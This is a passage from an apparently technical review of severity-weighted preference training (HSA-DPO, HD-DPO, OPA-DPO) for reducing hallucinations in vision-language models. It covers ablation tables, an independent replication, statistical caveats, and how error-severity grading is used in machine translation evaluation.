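| None | 47.3 | 7.6 | 0.58 |
| Plain DPO, 5,000 random images | 6.1 | 2.6 | 0.51 |
| Plain DPO, 5,000 selected images | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0.49 |
| The same, with the grade in the loss | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.44 |
| The same, with the grade also in the image encoder | 4.1 | 2.0 | 0.41 |

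The fourth row isolates the effect of the grade in the loss because it uses the same images as the third row. Xu and colleagues also applied HD-DPO to three other models, but compared each only with its untrained version. Those experiments show that the method as a whole works on different models, but not whether the grades contribute to the improvement.

Xu and colleagues report neither coverage nor the share of AMBER responses that contain a hallucination, so part of the improvement could come from shorter or vaguer descriptions. This objection applies less to MMHal-Bench, whose questions are specific.

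They also give no numbers for the tests in which 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 worked better than values closer together or further apart, so readers can't tell whether the difference was large or small enough to be chance. If they compared the spacings on the benchmarks they report, choosing the best one also makes the final results look slightly too good.

### Finding errors and grading them

Most of HSA-DPO's improvement comes from finding the errors. Xiao and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5 by changing how they produced the preference pairs:

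| Training | CHAIRs | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 36.4 | 51.0 | not reported |
| Rewritten responses, no detector | 42.1 | 32.4 | 52.1 | 0.79 |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0 | 27.3 | 53.6 | 0.67 |
| Detector, no grades (plain DPO) | 6.7 | 15.5 | 47.8 | 0.65 |
| Detector and grades (HSA-DPO) | 5.3 | 13.4 | 47.3 | 0.60 |

Without the detector, the rewriting model had to improve each response without knowing which sentences were wrong, and the resulting pairs barely helped. That run had no source of grades, so it presumably used plain DPO too. If so, pointing out the errors to the rewriting model lowered CHAIRs by 35.4 points, and adding grades to the loss lowered it by another 1.4. On AMBER, the corresponding reductions in Hal were 16.9 and 2.1 points.

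The severity grades look more useful when measured against the errors that plain DPO leaves. On Object HalBench, they removed about a fifth of the remaining hallucinated responses, and Xiao and colleagues emphasise this relative reduction. That is fair, since the last few errors may be the hardest to remove, but it also makes a change in very few responses sound large.

The run with coarse feedback is harder to interpret. It changed the unit of annotation and also replaced the detector with GPT-4V, so its higher hallucination rates may not be due to coarseness alone. The model in that run also mentioned more of what was in the images (53.6 per cent coverage, against 47.3 for HSA-DPO), so part of HSA-DPO's lead may come from describing less.

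In HD-DPO, plain DPO on random images accounts for 41.2 points of the 43.2-point reduction in CHAIRs, and putting the grade in the loss accounts for 1.1. The grade helped more on MMHal-Bench, where plain DPO on random images lowered the hallucination rate by 7 points and putting the grade in the loss lowered it by 5. This difference between the benchmarks may be noise, because MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions. If it is real, grades matter more for answering questions than for describing images.

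### Corrections that the model would rarely write

Yang and colleagues argue that the origin of the chosen response strongly affects training. They call a response on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, and off-policy if its probability is close to zero. Corrections by GPT-4V are often off-policy, and Yang and colleagues argue that a model trained with DPO can hardly learn from them.

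Their argument starts from the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The KL term in DPO's objective adds up, over all responses,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If the trained model gives a response a fixed positive probability while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero, this term grows without limit. No finite reward can then offset the penalty, so the trained model can't learn to produce a response that the reference model would never produce.

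Language models give almost no text a probability of exactly zero, so the practical question is how far DPO can raise an unlikely response. The exact solution to the objective provides an answer:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))/\beta}$$

Suppose a labeller prefers the corrected response to the original 99 times out of 100, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 4.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, ideal training multiplies the probability of the corrected response relative to the original by $e^{46}$, or about $10^{20}$. But if each token of a 100-token corrected response is on average four times less likely under the reference model than a token of the original, the corrected response starts out about $10^{60}$ times less likely. After ideal training it would still be $10^{40}$ times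 less likely, so the model would never write it.

The argument is weaker for small edits. Changing "red" to "green" in the description of the beach makes one word less likely but barely changes the probability of most others, so DPO can easily reverse the order of the two responses. The threshold in Yang and colleagues' definition also works poorly for long texts, because any particular 100-token response is extremely improbable, even one the model has just written. The relevant measure is how probable a correction is compared with the model's usual output.

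Yang and colleagues measured how far training moved the model on 200 heavily revised responses. For the 7B model, plain DPO produced an average KL divergence from the starting model of 0.039 per token. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected responses and reference answers produced 0.276, and DPO after this fine-tuning produced 0.025, measured from the fine-tuned model. DPO moved the model only slightly in both cases, and fine-tuning accounted for most of the increase in the corrections' likelihood.

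They also removed the components of OPA-DPO in turn:

| Component removed | 7B, AMBER Hal | 7B, CHAIRs | 13B, AMBER Hal | 13B, CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 13.00 | 12.8 | 16.33 |
| Severity and image-error weights | 12.6 | 17.00 | 14.6 | 18.33 |
| Anchors | 13.2 | 14.33 | 13.5 | 17.33 |
| Comparison of intact and masked images | 15.4 | 14.67 | 16.9 | 21.33 |
| Fine-tuning before DPO | 22.6 | 23.00 | 27.5 | 32.67 |

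Removing the initial fine-tuning has by far the largest effect. This is not quite a test of the on-policy argument, however, because fine-tuning on good answers reduces hallucinations by itself. If fine-tuning and DPO worked independently, each would remove its own proportion of the hallucinations. The next table compares this prediction with the measured result:

| Model and score | Untrained | Fine-tuning only | DPO only | Both, predicted | Both, measured |
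|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, CHAIRs | 55.7 | 28.0 | 23.0 | 11.6 | 13.0 |
| 7B, AMBER Hal | 34.7 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 11.6 |
| 13B, CHAIRs | 51.0 | 31.3 | 32.7 | 20.1 | 16.3 |
| 13B, AMBER Hal | 31.8 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 18.5 | 12.8 |

The combination did better than the prediction in three of the four cases. Fine-tuning seems to make DPO more effective, as Yang and colleagues claim, but much of fine-tuning's benefit would exist without this interaction.

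HD-DPO's results are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that DPO barely learns from outside corrections. Xu and colleagues also used GPT-4V's corrections, and plain DPO on 5,000 random pairs cut CHAIRs from 47.3 to 6.1. Yang and colleagues used the same base model and 4,800 examples, but DPO without fine-tuning lowered CHAIRs only to 23.0. Xu and colleagues trained only on image descriptions, the task that CHAIR tests, and used a higher learning rate, which may explain some of the difference. Their model may also have learned to describe less, which can't be ruled out without coverage figures.

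HSA-DPO fits the on-policy argument better than Yang and colleagues suggest. They list it among the methods with off-policy corrections, but LLaVA-1.5-13B rewrote the responses used to train a model of the same kind, so the corrected text was probably close to what the trained model would write. Plain DPO on these pairs reduced LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs by 86 per cent. It reduced Qwen-VL's by only 60 per cent, perhaps because Qwen-VL was learning from another model's text, if LLaVA-1.5 rewrote those responses too. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

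The last two tables also show why comparisons between published methods reveal little about severity grades. OPA-DPO's 13B model has a slightly lower hallucination rate on AMBER than HSA-DPO's (12.8 against 13.4 per cent), although OPA-DPO's published severity weights favour accurate sentences over bad ones. Differences in the preference pairs and the rest of the training can easily outweigh the effect of the grades.

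### The weights in OPA-DPO

Yang and colleagues removed the severity weights and the image-error weights together and kept the initial fine-tuning. Without the weights, the 7B model hallucinated in 12 more of its 300 Object HalBench responses, and the 13B model in 6 more. On AMBER, the hallucination rate rose by 1.0 points for the 7B model and 1.8 points for the 13B model. Coverage fell by 1.7 points for the 7B model and rose by half a point for the 13B model, so the weights had no consistent effect on how complete the descriptions were.

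The image-error weights, which do not depend on severity, may explain the entire difference. The severity weights may also have helped for a reason unrelated to severity. They are all at least 1, and most are higher, so removing them weakens one term of the loss relative to the others. To separate these explanations, Yang and colleagues would have needed to remove each kind of weight in a separate run and keep the average weight constant.

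### Chance and selection

On Object HalBench's 300 images, HSA-DPO's improvement on LLaVA-1.5 from 6.7 to 5.3 per cent is a fall from 20 hallucinated responses to 16. Yang and colleagues mention that some studies used only 50 instances, and they omit HSA-DPO's results on this benchmark from their comparison. But 6.7, 5.3, 14.3 and 11.0 per cent all correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 300, and none does out of 50.

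At best, HSA-DPO corrected four responses that plain DPO got wrong and made no new mistakes. Even if the two methods were equally good, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight, so this result alone is no evidence that the grades helped. The same is true of HD-DPO's improvement on MMHal-Bench, from 47 hallucinated answers to 42. If we again assume that no answer got worse, five answers changed, and they would all change in the same direction by chance one time in sixteen.

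Qwen-VL's improvement on Object HalBench is larger, from 43 hallucinated responses to 33. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many responses changed in each direction, which affects how likely a gap this large is to arise by chance. It would be very unlikely if ten responses had improved and none had got worse, but would happen about one time in ten if 20 had improved and 10 had got worse.

LLaVA-1.5's strongest result is on AMBER. Out of 1,004 responses, about 156 contained a hallucinated object after plain DPO and 135 after HSA-DPO. A net improvement of 21 would be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if fewer than about 115 responses changed in either direction. This is plausible, because two models trained on the same pairs probably make many of the same mistakes. For Qwen-VL, the net improvement was only about seven responses.

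These calculations cover only the choice of test images. Retraining the same model with a different random seed, which changes the order of the examples and other random choices, would also change the results, but none of the three papers reports repeated training runs. Yang and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely next token during evaluation, which removes randomness from the test but not from training.

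Their other experiments give a rough idea of the variation between runs. They trained OPA-DPO with four different shares of masked pixels and described the effect of this setting as slight. The 7B model's CHAIRs scores were 14.67, 13.00, 14.67 and 13.33 per cent. This range of 1.67 points is larger than the improvement from adding grades to the loss in HSA-DPO with LLaVA-1.5 (1.4 points) or in HD-DPO (1.1 points). AMBER's hallucination rate varied by only 0.9 points across the same four runs, which again makes HSA-DPO's 2.1-point improvement on that measure more credible. The 13B model's results varied somewhat more, but two of its four rows are identical on every score, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.

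The same runs are evidence of a bias in OPA-DPO's ablation. Masking 30 per cent of the pixels gave the lowest CHAIRs for both models, and Yang and colleagues used this setting for the full method. The full method's score is therefore the best of several runs, while they report only one run without the weights. Using the average of the four 7B runs (13.9 per cent) instead of the best reduces the benefit of the weights on Object HalBench from 4.0 points to 3.1.

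### Missing controls

Even if the improvements in HSA-DPO and HD-DPO are real, they may not come from the information in the severity grades. The multiplier also changes how strongly training pushes against rejected responses on average, and neither ablation separates the two effects.

Neither paper reports a run with the average score for every pair or one with shuffled grades, although each would need only one more training run on existing data. If either had performed as well as the graded run, the grades would have been unnecessary.

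These controls matter more for HD-DPO, because the full method also uses the score in the image encoder. A fixed increase for the regions that correspond to corrected sentences might improve the model without grading, since it points the model to the places where it made mistakes. Xu and colleagues added the image-encoder step after adding the grade to the loss, and every score improved further except MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, which fell by 0.3 points.

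### Severe and mild errors

Severity grades are meant to reduce grave errors more than trivial ones. None of the three papers counts the remaining errors by grade, so none shows that this happened. Hallucinations could fall overall even if only trivial errors disappeared and the grave ones remained.

The mean severity in the HSA-DPO paper comes closest to a test, but it depends on both the number of errors and their severity. Suppose 10 of 100 responses contain one major error each, 20 contain one minor error each, and the rest contain none. If major errors are graded 3, minor errors 1 and error-free responses 0, the mean is 0.50. Removing five major errors lowers it to 0.35, and so does removing 15 minor ones.

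Mean severity also fell by only 8 per cent from plain DPO to HSA-DPO, while AMBER's hallucination rate fell by 14 per cent and CHAIRs by 21 per cent. If training had removed the most severe errors first, mean severity should have fallen faster than the number of errors. This is only weak evidence against the claim that HSA-DPO prioritises severe errors, because the scores do not cover the same errors.

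GPT-4V must have been counting many errors that AMBER does not. If 13.4 per cent of the responses contained a hallucination and every one was major, the mean would be 0.40, well below the reported 0.60. Some of the difference probably comes from wrong attributes and relationships, which AMBER's generative scores do not cover. False alarms may account for the rest, since GPT-4V flagged most of the clean segments in Xiao and colleagues' detection test. If false alarms added 0.40 to both means, the true mean would have fallen by 20 per cent, from 0.25 to 0.20. The reported means could therefore reflect a large reduction in severity or almost none.

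Xiao and colleagues break down their results by type of error. HSA-DPO improved LLaVA-1.5 most on questions about whether objects exist and how many there are, and least on questions about actions and relations. They suggest that the training data contained few relationship errors and that such errors are harder to correct. Invented objects tend to get high severity grades, so we would expect this pattern if the grades worked. But they compare HSA-DPO with the original LLaVA-1.5, and plain DPO might have produced the same pattern.

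An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that weighting one type of error more heavily may not do much to target it. They trained LLaVA-1.5 separately on 1,000 examples of each of their six error types:

| Type of error in the training data | CHAIRs | AMBER CHAIR | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.3 | 7.6 | 0.58 |
| Object | 36.7 | 5.1 | 0.53 |
| Attribute | 37.7 | 5.5 | 0.58 |
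| Miscellaneous | 38.6 | 5.7 | 0.55 |
| Number | 40.7 | 5.9 | 0.54 |
| Position | 42.0 | 5.8 | 0.53 |
| Action | 43.0 | 6.4 | 0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that object errors are the most important type to address. But training on attribute errors reduced invented objects almost as much as training on object errors, which should have had a clear advantage on CHAIR because it counts only invented objects. Any kind of correction may have made the model more cautious in general, or the corrected descriptions may have contained fewer objects. In either case, shifting weight from attribute errors to object errors within a mixed training set would change the result only a little.

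A direct test would have people grade the errors in both models' responses as minor, moderate or major, without knowing which model wrote them, and compare the counts. Object HalBench is too small for this, because 20 hallucinated responses after plain DPO and 16 after HSA-DPO would put only a few cases in each grade. AMBER would be more useful, with 156 and 135 hallucinated responses, and graders could also include wrong colours and relationships. Even on AMBER, if a fifth of the hallucinated responses contained a major error, there would be about 31 such responses after plain DPO. HSA-DPO would have to roughly halve that number before the reduction clearly exceeded what chance could produce in two independent samples.

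## An independent comparison on released severity data

Xiao and colleagues released their preference pairs and severity scores, so other researchers can repeat the comparison between plain DPO and HSA-DPO. Alqahtani and colleagues at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals did this with 8,386 released pairs and got almost identical results from the two methods.

Alqahtani and colleagues trained four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, each for one epoch (a single pass through the data), with 32 pairs per update, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and $\beta = 0.1$. One version used plain DPO, and another used HSA-DPO with the released scores as multipliers. The other two used a severity margin and trained on pairs that model judges had checked and partly repaired.

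### Checking and repairing the pairs

The chosen responses in the released data can still contain hallucinations, because an open model wrote them from another model's list of errors. Alqahtani and colleagues therefore gave each pair and its image to two judge models, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini. Each judge assessed whether the chosen response was clearly better grounded in the image, without losing essential content or adding an important new error. A pair stayed in the data if either judge approved it. If both rejected it, they used LLaVA-1.5-7B to revise the chosen response and GPT-4.1-mini to decide whether the revised pair could go back in.

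They ran this procedure twice. In the zero-shot version, the judges had only written instructions. In the two-shot version, they also saw two worked examples, an approval and a rejection.

| Number of pairs | Zero-shot | Two-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 8,386 | 8,386 |
| Approved by at least one judge | 7,818 | 7,132 |
| Rejected by both judges | 568 | 1,254 |
| Repaired | 473 | 1,063 |
| Approved after repair | 244 | 746 |
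| Used in training | 8,062 | 7,874 |

The zero-shot judges approved 93 per cent of the released pairs, but this figure is high because a pair needed approval from only one of the two judges. If both judges were equally lenient and decided independently, each would have approved only 74 per cent. The judges also saw the original list of errors and grades, which may have inclined them to accept any response that removed the listed errors, even if the list was wrong. Nobody compared their decisions with human ones.

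### Results

| Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cog | AMBER Cover | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 53.00 | 15.72 | 7.70 | 35.90 | 4.30 | 51.70 | 84.18 |
| Plain DPO | 37.67 | 11.98 | 5.20 | 25.20 | 2.50 | 49.90 | 83.88 |
| HSA-DPO | 38.00 | 11.74 | 5.50 | 25.10 | 2.50 | 50.00 | 83.91 |
| Margin, zero-shot | 36.00 | 10.41 | 5.30 | 25.50 | 2.50 | 49.60 | 83.87 |
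| Margin, two-shot | 40.33 | 12.81 | 5.60 | 26.90 | 2.70 | 50.40 | not available |

All four trained models hallucinated less than the base model in their descriptions, but also mentioned slightly less of what was in the images. Adding severity to the loss made no clear difference.

On Object HalBench's 300 images, plain DPO produced 113 hallucinated responses and HSA-DPO 114. On AMBER's 1,004 images, the published rates correspond to 253 and 252 hallucinated responses. On POPE's 3,000 adversarial questions, the accuracies Alqahtani and colleagues report correspond to 2,550 and 2,551 correct answers. The net difference between the two methods is therefore one item on each benchmark.

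This comparison should have detected an effect as large as the one in the original paper, where HSA-DPO left LLaVA-1.5 with about a fifth fewer hallucinated responses than plain DPO on Object HalBench and 14 per cent fewer on AMBER. The same proportional reductions here would have been about 24 and 34 responses. The standard errors of these differences would be about 12 and 19 responses if the two models' errors were independent, and they are probably smaller because both models described the same images. The results are therefore fairly good evidence against a proportional benefit of that size in this setting, but the comparison could easily have missed a benefit of a point or two.

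The margin model with zero-shot judging had the lowest CHAIRs score, with 108 hallucinated responses, five fewer than plain DPO. The standard error of a rate near 37 per cent is 2.8 points, or about eight responses, so a difference of five is weak evidence that the margin helped. On AMBER, the same model had three more hallucinated responses than plain DPO.

The two-shot model did worst of the trained models on every hallucination measure, although its data contained three times as many approved repairs. It had 13 more hallucinated responses than the zero-shot model on Object HalBench and 14 more on AMBER. The Object HalBench difference would be statistically significant only if fewer than about 40 responses changed between hallucinated and not hallucinated, in either direction. The two-shot model also had 6 per cent fewer updates than plain DPO, but that can't explain much of its worse result.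 Plain DPO removed 46 hallucinated responses, so if improvement were proportional to training, 6 per cent fewer updates would remove about three fewer.

Coverage offers a simpler explanation. From lowest to highest, the trained models rank zero-shot margin, plain DPO, HSA-DPO and two-shot margin on both coverage and CHAIRs. The models may differ mainly in how much they mention, and the zero-shot model may make slightly fewer errors because it mentions slightly less. However, with only four models, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24, and the order on AMBER's Hal score is not exactly the same.

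The base model has the highest F1 on POPE, but only by a tiny margin. The published figures fit a test with 1,500 present and 1,500 absent objects. The base model recognised 1,187 of the present objects, while the three trained models with valid results recognised between 1,171 and 1,175. The trained models wrongly accepted between 120 and 127 absent objects, compared with 133 for the base model. Training made the models slightly less likely to answer yes, which lost about as many correct answers as it gained.

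Alqahtani and colleagues warn against crediting any single component for the margin models' results, because judging, repair, the loss and the number of pairs all changed together. They also note that they used only one base model, did not repeat training with different random seeds, and did not have people check the pairs. The comparison between plain DPO and HSA-DPO avoids the first problem because both used the same pairs, but it shares the other limitations.

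### Why the margin could do little

The margin in these experiments was too small to test whether margins work. Alqahtani and colleagues set $\lambda = 0.5$, so a response with the highest severity score gets a margin of 0.5. Multiplying by $\beta = 0.1$ reduces this to a shift of 0.05 inside the logistic function. At the start of training, the gradient weights are:

| Severity score | Margin | Shift inside the logistic function | Initial gradient weight | Increase over plain DPO |
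|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | 0 | 0.5000 | none |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.0167 | 0.5042 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.0333 | 0.5083 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.0500 | 0.5125 | 2.5% |

A major error therefore gets only 1.7 per cent more weight than a minor one. Even late in training, the highest score adds at most 5.1 per cent to plain DPO's weight. HSA-DPO's multiplier, by contrast, triples the initial push on the rejected response when the score rises from 1 to 3.

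The margin also requires very little extra separation. Making each token in a 100-token rejected response about 0.5 per cent less likely would widen the preference gap by 0.5.

Giving a major error 50 per cent more initial weight than plain DPO does would require a $\lambda$ of about 11. In offset DPO's formula, the same value of 0.5 would have raised the initial weight from 0.500 to 0.622.

The zero-shot margin run therefore nearly repeats plain DPO. Its loss is almost the same, and 97 per cent of its training pairs also appear, unchanged, in the plain DPO run. The 1.67-point gap between their CHAIRs scores may be normal variation between similar runs. The scores of the four OPA-DPO runs that differed only in how much of each image was masked also span 1.67 points.

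### Why hallucinations fell less than in the original paper

Plain DPO reduced CHAIRs by 29 per cent in this study, from 53.00 to 37.67, but by 86 per cent in the original one. The reduction was also smaller on AMBER, where Hal fell by 30 per cent in this study and 57 per cent in the original. The amount of data can't explain these differences, because Xiao and colleagues had already reduced CHAIRs below GPT-4V's 13.6 per cent with about 8,000 pairs.

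Xu and colleagues' run of plain DPO on random images helps to narrow down the causes:

| Plain DPO run | Model | Pairs | Epochs | Probable writer of the rejected responses | CHAIRs before | CHAIRs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | about 8,000 | 2 | the same model | 46.3 | 6.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5,000 | 2 | the same model | 47.3 | 6.1 |
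| Alqahtani and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8,386 | 1 | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 53.0 | 37.7 |

The model size and number of epochs in the first row come from the training instructions that Xiao and colleagues published with their code. All three runs probably used the same $\beta$ and learning rate.

Model size is an unlikely explanation. Xu and colleagues' 7B model improved as much as the original 13B one. When Yang and colleagues left out the fine-tuning stage of OPA-DPO, training reduced CHAIRs by 59 per cent for the 7B model and by only 36 per cent for the 13B model.

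Training length probably explains some of the difference, since the original code makes two passes through the data and Alqahtani and colleagues made one. Coverage also fell less here, by 1.8 points under plain DPO instead of 3.2, which suggests that the model moved less from its starting point. But Xu and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs, so their two epochs amounted to only about 156 updates, compared with about 262 in Alqahtani and colleagues' single epoch. A short run can reduce hallucinations a great deal if the pairs suit the model.

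That leaves the source of the errors in the released pairs, which is probably LLaVA-1.5-13B, because Xiao and colleagues generated faulty responses with the model they intended to train. A 7B model trained on these pairs learns to avoid another model's false sentences. This changes its descriptions very little if it would rarely have written those sentences anyway. The two models come from the same family and probably share many mistakes, which may be why training still helped.

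Other work supports this explanation. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models only on sentences that the models had written themselves. At each step of a description, they sampled several possible next sentences and used two object detectors to find those that mentioned absent objects. They then paired a faulty sentence with a sound one that followed the same text. The method used no severity grades, yet it reduced hallucinations on Object HalBench by about 92 per cent. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the starting CHAIRs was 52.7 per cent, almost the same as in Alqahtani and colleagues' study. The two methods differ in many other ways, so this is not a direct test.

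Differences in evaluation may also contribute. Xu and colleagues report a CHAIRs of 33.2 per cent for POVID, a method that trains on deliberately inserted errors, while Peng and colleagues report 33.4, Xiao and colleagues 48.1, and Yang and colleagues 50.7. Alqahtani and colleagues caution that their local scores may not be comparable with published ones. Comparisons within their study are safer because all the scores come from the same evaluation.

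Short training alone is a weak explanation for the tie between plain DPO and HSA-DPO, because HSA-DPO's multiplier separates severe from mild errors most strongly at the start of training. Unfamiliar errors are a better explanation, since grading them can't help much if the model learns little from them. The released scores could also explain the tie. If most of them are close to 1, HSA-DPO's loss is nearly the same as plain DPO's, and the two should give similar results whether or not severity grading is useful.

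### HSA-DPO as a baseline in other papers

Other papers that discuss HSA-DPO add little evidence on whether its results hold up. Yang and colleagues included it among their 13B baselines but copied its scores from the original paper, although they retested several other methods. Xu and colleagues cited it as the earlier method that used severity, but compared HD-DPO with four other methods instead.

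In Yang and colleagues' table, the original HSA-DPO model has an accuracy of 84.0 per cent and a precision of 80.2 per cent on POPE. Together with the published F1 of 84.9, these figures imply that it answered yes to about 56 per cent of the questions, compared with 43 per cent for Alqahtani and colleagues' version. The two models, or the two evaluations, must therefore have differed in more than the number of hallucinations in descriptions.

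The HSA-DPO paper may have compared its trained 13B model with an untrained 7B one. It gives an AMBER Hal of 36.4 per cent for its base model. When Yang and colleagues retested the untrained models, they measured 34.7 per cent for the 7B model and 31.8 for the 13B. The paper's CHAIR and Cog scores for its base model are also closer to those of the 7B model. If so, the paper overstated the improvement, because HSA-DPO's fall to 13.4 per cent is a reduction of 58 per cent from 31.8, instead of 63 per cent from 36.4.

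Xiao and colleagues have since released their trained 13B adapter, a small set of weights that turns the base model into the HSA-DPO model, so anyone can check its scores without training anything. Testing the severity grades does require training, but the published code has a switch for the rejected-response scores. Training the 13B model with the switch on and off, for two epochs and with several random seeds, would repeat the original comparison on the model for which the pairs were made.

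## Severity grades in translation and medicine

Translators and doctors had practical reasons to grade errors before anyone trained models on the grades. A client has to decide whether a translation is usable, and a radiologist has to decide whether a mistake in a report could affect a patient's care. People can check the grades against these decisions. A similar purpose is harder to find when grading errors in descriptions of everyday photographs.

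### The MQM scheme

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for evaluating translations. Annotators highlight each error and give it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it to machine translation. Professional translators annotated texts from WMT 2020, an annual translation competition, using three levels:

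- Major: the error may confuse or mislead the reader, because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in an important place.
- Minor: the meaning survives and the reader is not confused, but the text becomes less clear, fluent or appealing.
- Neutral: the annotator would have preferred something else, but it is not an error.

Many versions of MQM add a critical level for errors that do disproportionate harm in a particular application. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because they expected annotators of general text to decide subjectively which errors were critical.

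A minor error adds 1 point and a major error adds 5, so a segment with one major and two minor errors scores 7. A minor punctuation error adds only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to annotate scores 25. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced ranking translation systems consistently with telling them apart. The weight is not an estimate of how much more harm a major error does than a minor one.

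Other users of similar scales chose different numbers. Freitag and colleagues say the MQM standard recommended scores of 1, 10 and 100, while a guide to MQM called *Preliminary Stage* gives defaults of 1, 5 and 25. The European Parliament uses multipliers of 50, 150 and 1,500, and reserves the last for errors that make a text unfit for use.

| Scheme | Major relative to minor | Top level relative to minor |
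|---|---|---|
| MQM standard, as cited in 2021 | 10 | 100 |
| MQM guide | 5 | 25 |
| European Parliament | 3 | 30 |

Transius, a centre for legal translation at the University of Geneva, penalises the same type of error differently depending on the text. A punctuation error, for example, may be critical in a sensitive passage but trivial elsewhere.

Only some MQM errors are hallucinations. The accuracy category covers mistranslations and additions, which the source text does not support, as well as omissions and untranslated words. Based on Freitag and colleagues' published counts, accuracy errors made up about 83 per cent of major errors in English–German and 77 per cent in Chinese–English, but only about a third of the remaining errors. The distinction between minor and major errors therefore partly reflects the difference between poor style and false content.

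### Agreement between translators

Professional annotators agree only moderately about errors in translations. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compares three independent rounds of human annotation from WMT 2023 with each other and with those of four language models. It measures agreement with F1 scores, counting two highlighted spans as a match if they overlap by at least one character. For the severity scores, the spans must also have the same grade.

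| What had to match | Two humans | A human and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Location only | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Location and "major" | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Location and "minor" | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |

The best models nearly matched human agreement on major errors but reached only about half the human level on minor ones. Human annotators rarely agreed that a text had no errors, with an F1 of 0.10. The segments were long, and almost any long translation contains something that one annotator would change.

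These scores combine disagreement over whether something is an error with disagreement over how serious it is. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the two. In the study, translators reviewed existing annotations without knowing who had made them. They deleted 21 to 25 per cent of the errors another translator had marked and changed the span, category or severity of 12 to 13 per cent. They therefore left the severity unchanged for at least 83 per cent of the errors they kept. They also marked new errors, more than half as many as the original annotations contained.

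Most of this disagreement concerned which errors to mark, whereas on factual questions raters agree better on whether a statement is false than on how bad it is. Many minor translation errors are matters of taste, which may explain the difference. But the reviewers could see the existing grades and may have accepted some too readily. When Riley and colleagues marked random words as major errors, reviewers left 13 per cent of these fake errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 25 per cent in English–German.

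Some annotators are also much harsher than others. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, the average penalty per Chinese–English segment ranged from 3.50 for the most lenient annotator to 6.27 for the harshest, although each annotated similar amounts of text from every system.

Published agreement figures also depend heavily on the statistic used. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) gives a segment-level kappa of 0.21 for the WMT 2020 English–German annotations. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites a pairwise agreement of 0.58 from Freitag and colleagues' work.

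### Severity as a reward for each token

Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, used severity grades in reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The model writes a translation, and xCOMET, a model trained to evaluate translations, marks its errors as minor, major or critical. A severity map then turns each grade into a reward for every token in the marked span. In its simplest form, training maximises

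$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $R_t$ is its reward. Ramos and colleagues mainly used PPO, a more stable algorithm that replaces $R_t$ with an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. Under PPO, a token with a positive reward can still become less likely if it earns less than usual.

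They compared five maps on English–French translation with NLLB, a dedicated translation model that they had already fine-tuned on human translations. COMET22 is a learned score of translation quality:

| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | – | – | – | – | 86.01 |
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
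| MQM reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Their own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Their own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

MQM's weights, which work well for ranking translation systems, did not improve the model. The model improved with a different set of scores, which barely separates the higher grades. A minor error scores 4 points below correct text, a major error 6 and a critical error 7, so the penalty for a major error is only 1.5 times that for a minor one. The largest step is between correct text and a minor error, the distinction that the language models in Almaghout and colleagues' study drew least accurately.

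Ramos and colleagues attribute their map's success to the gradual steps between its rewards, but the reversed version has steps of the same sizes and did no better than fine-tuning alone. The maps also differ in sign and scale, which can affect training regardless of severity. If token rewards are added together, a translation with ten correct tokens scores 80 under the successful map, and adding a critically wrong eleventh token raises the total to 81. Under MQM's weights, the same addition lowers the total from 0 to −25. An all-positive map can therefore reward a model for inventing extra text, although Ramos and colleagues expected PPO's limit on each update to reduce the bias towards length.

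The binary map is not a fair control for severity either, because its rewards span a different range. A better control would give 8 points to correct tokens and about 3 to all faulty ones. The table also reports only one run per map, on one language pair.

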